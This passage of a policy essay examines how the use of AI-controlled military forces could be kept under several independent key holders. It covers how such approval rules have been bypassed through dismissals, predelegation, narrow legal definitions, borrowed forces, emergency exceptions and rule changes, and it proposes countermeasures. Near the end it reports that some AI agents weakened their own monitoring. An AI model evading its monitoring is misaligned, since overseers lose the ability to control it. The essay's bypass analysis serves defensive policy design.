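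On the same day, the Court upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition." A new board with keys to robots could not claim such a tradition. The justices did not settle the position of some specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, or of lower officials whom the President does not appoint himself. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may also affect the job protection of civil servants. If it does, officials who refuse an unlawful order would be easier to dismiss.

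Lawsuits are also slow. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her while it considered the case, and the final ruling came 15 months after her dismissal. Even a key holder who won would probably get the job back long after the robots had acted.

The best countermeasure is to give at least one key to someone the President did not appoint and cannot remove. Giving it to a committee of Congress would raise the *Chadha* problem. A federal judge may be a better choice, at least for deciding whether an order is lawful, because judges already approve search warrants in advance and the President cannot dismiss them. Because the President nominates judges, the law should also prevent him from choosing which judge hears the request.

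A board inside the executive branch could still be useful with the right voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to approve a deployment, and the President dismisses the two members who object. The remaining three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a fourth. Such paralysis would be a serious problem for a business regulator, but here it would leave the machines locked. Congress would have to forbid temporary appointees, and even then a friendly Senate could confirm replacements quickly. A court might also strike the board down, because military orders are closer to the President's own powers than business regulation is.

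### Approving in advance

Predelegation leaves the key holders in office but removes the need for their approval. The clearest example is a set of instructions President Eisenhower gave his senior commanders, which Burr (2001) published and analyzed in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower first gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for wider permission, and officials were still revising the detailed instructions in 1960. The instructions allowed the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others, to use nuclear weapons if the country or a major American force abroad came under attack and there was no time, or no way, to reach the President.

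The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), top commanders still had advance authority in the early 1960s, around the time President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

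Eisenhower knew the danger of letting a local commander decide, which he said "would be getting pretty far out." He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority by accident, and he had Thomas Gates, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, meet the commanders to make sure they agreed on what the instructions meant. Commanders' permission to decide lapsed as soon as they could reach the President or his successor.

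That limit is worth copying, but it lets the commander decide whether the President is out of reach. A disloyal commander might cut the President's communications, much as the plotters of August 1991 cut Gorbachev's phone lines. Someone outside the command should therefore have to confirm that contact has been lost.

The best general countermeasure is to treat advance permission as a use of the force, so that every key holder would have to agree to it. The permission would specify the targets, the area and an expiry date. It should never cover the country's own territory, except perhaps for shooting down incoming missiles.

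It would be more dangerous to give advance permission to AI forces than it was for Eisenhower to give it to his commanders. He trusted them to understand the purpose of his instructions as well as the wording, and a commander could still hold back if something looked wrong. Thousands of machines with the same instruction might all act as soon as its conditions seemed to be met.

### Defining the act as outside the rule

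The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities", a term the law does not define, to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president generally has to withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation.

In 2011 the United States took part in an air campaign in Libya, and the 60th day passed on May 20 without authorization. A month later Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, argued before a Senate committee in *Libya and War Powers* that the operation did not amount to hostilities because it was limited in four ways.

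- The mission was narrow, with American forces supporting an operation that NATO led.
- American forces faced little danger. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
- The fighting was unlikely to escalate, since there were no American ground troops.
- The military means were modest. The United States mostly provided intelligence and refueling, and its own strikes were confined to air defenses and to limited attacks by Predator drones.

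Koh said he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four had been missing. He had some good arguments. Congress had deliberately left the term vague in 1973, and leaders of both parties agreed in 2011 that the operation was legal. Earlier administrations had made bolder claims, including in Lebanon, where attacks killed four marines.

But his position was awkward. Senator Richard Lugar pointed to a 1973 House report explaining that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because "hostilities" was somewhat broader. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, conceded that American forces were in an armed conflict under international law. The administration was therefore saying that the operation was an armed conflict but did not amount to "hostilities", the broader term. Koh replied that the House report gave no clear guidance on what either term meant.

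At the same hearing, Fisher (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, also examined the claim that the President could get authorization from the UN Security Council instead of Congress. A president faced with an unwilling key holder could likewise argue that approval from a friendlier body was enough.

If danger to American troops decides what counts as hostilities, the law restrains a military less as it automates, and an army made up entirely of robots could fight for years without ever being in hostilities. In late 2025 the Trump administration relied on this definition to defend its attacks on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* quoted an official saying that the War Powers Resolution applied at most to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way." Drones were carrying out most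 of the strikes, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* noted that the argument resembled the one made over Libya. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* objected that the strikes had to end after 60 days unless Congress authorized them.

A president can also argue that the 60-day clock has stopped. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* disputes the White House's claim in May 2026 that a ceasefire with Iran had ended the hostilities and stopped the clock.

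Legislators could make this route harder by defining the rule in terms that are hard to dispute, such as the number of armed machines in a named area. They could also have someone other than the commander decide whether the rule applies. Congress avoided a precise definition in 1973 partly because it might hamper future presidents in unforeseen situations. That is a good reason for flexibility in foreign wars, but a much weaker reason for flexibility in a rule that forbids more than 50 armed robots in the capital without a judge's approval.

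A physical lock helps too, because a legal opinion cannot supply a missing key. It might still persuade the person who holds one.

### Using forces the scheme does not cover

A leader can also avoid the approval requirement by using a force it doesn't cover. The Libya campaign is again an example. After NATO took command in April 2011, other countries flew the overwhelming majority of the strike missions, and Koh pointed out that the 60-day limit applies only to American forces.

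The law's drafters foresaw part of this. They remembered the American advisers secretly assigned to foreign armies in Vietnam and Laos, so they included a clause covering American personnel who coordinate or accompany foreign troops in hostilities. Koh argued that the clause requires only a report to Congress, because otherwise lending a single service member to a foreign force could start the 60-day clock.

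But he also told the senators that American help had been critical to the mission's success. Borrowed forces often depend on the country that borrows them, so a rule covering refueling, intelligence and communications would be harder to avoid than one covering only strikes.

At home, a leader might turn to the police, a private contractor or a new guard force outside the army, as rulers who feared coups have often done. AI could make it easier to build such a force in secret. Forethought warns that advanced AI systems could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might report the project.

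The best countermeasure is to apply the rule to every armed machine that the government owns, hires or directs, whichever agency operates it. Inspectors from outside the executive branch would need to count the machines and trace their funding. Forethought also recommends that AI developers share information about how they use their computing power, which might expose a large weapons project that does not appear in any budget.

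### Invoking an emergency

Many approval rules have an exception for emergencies, and the person who wants to act often decides whether there is one. Under a 1956 agreement, for example, senior commanders could decide that there was an emergency and start the transfer of the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons.

An exception can easily undo the protection that the keys provide. Three independent key holders who would each approve an improper order 10% of the time would all approve it only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that one officer can bypass them by declaring an emergency, and that this officer has a 10% chance of doing so improperly. The chance that the order goes through by one path or the other rises to

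1 − 0.999 × 0.9 ≈ 10.1%

This is slightly worse than a single key holder with no exception. If a second person, equally reliable and independent of the officer, also had to confirm the emergency, the figure would fall to about 1.1%. Even then, the exception would account for most of the remaining risk.

The best countermeasure is to let one person declare the emergency and a separate body end it immediately, a power South Korea's National Assembly used in 2024. The exception should also unlock only the systems the emergency requires. A missile attack justifies unlocking air defenses, but not robots stationed near a parliament. Permission should lapse within hours unless the ordinary key holders renew it.

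### Changing the scheme

A leader who controls the rules can change them and then follow them exactly. Soviet leaders did this when they repeatedly abolished and restored the requirement for a commissar's signature by decree. The team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command has suggested that the U.S. defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

A court can also change a scheme to the disadvantage of the legislature that designed it, as the *Slaughter* ruling shows. Congress had given the commissions broad powers while limiting the President's control over their members. The Court removed the limit and left the powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted such powers without the limit. Congress could now take the powers back, but Gorsuch expected a president to veto any such law, so Congress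 might need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

A statute on AI forces should therefore specify what happens if a court strikes down the approval requirement. Otherwise, a successful lawsuit could let the president use the forces without the key holders' approval. If the permission to use the forces ended with the requirement, he would have to return to Congress for new permission, so he would gain much less by challenging it.

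Changes to the scheme should also take effect only after a delay. If the old rules stayed in force for 90 days, legislators and judges would have time to object before the machines followed new ones.

Such rules may not be enough if the machines don't follow them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

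### What a breakable rule is worth

Even if every rule can be bypassed, defenders of these schemes reply that a rule still helps if breaking it takes time, needs accomplices and is visible to others. Forethought similarly argues that even safeguards a determined leader could remove might deter leaders from considering a power grab, since they may think of it only when they see a clear opportunity.

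The best evidence that delay is useful comes from Seoul, where a delay of about an hour gave the Assembly time to vote. The Atomic Energy Commission's delay in 1961 also gave a new president a chance to review his predecessor's order. In both cases, somebody had the authority to use the extra time, and a delay is much less useful if nobody can act before it ends.

Needing accomplices makes a plot harder to keep secret, because any of them may talk. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with three people then has about a 14% chance of exposure, while one with 20 people has about a 64% chance. An arrangement in which one official can dismiss a key holder, declare an emergency and approve new software loses most of this protection. Dividing those powers among several offices would restore some of it, provided no single leader could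 replace all the officials.

Public exposure has worked as a check in some cases but not in others. When Nixon forced out his Attorney General in 1973, the public outcry helped start the impeachment process. But according to Burr, the existence of Eisenhower's predelegation instructions became public only in the early 1980s. John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, worried that allies who learned of them might try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions and to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. The all-zeros setting on the Minuteman panels apparently escaped notice in Washington for years, and Bybit's signers discovered that they had approved a theft only after the money was gone.

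Public knowledge did not stop the Libya campaign either. The administration defended its reading of the law in an open hearing more than a month after the deadline, and American forces kept flying. No part of the operation depended on Congress's approval, and many who could have objected supported it.

Visibility therefore helps most when the people who see the violation can stop it. For AI forces, the other key holders should receive an automatic notice whenever someone replaces a key holder, grants advance permission, declares an emergency or changes the rules. Any of them should then be able to keep the machines at their base until a court or the legislature has reviewed the change.
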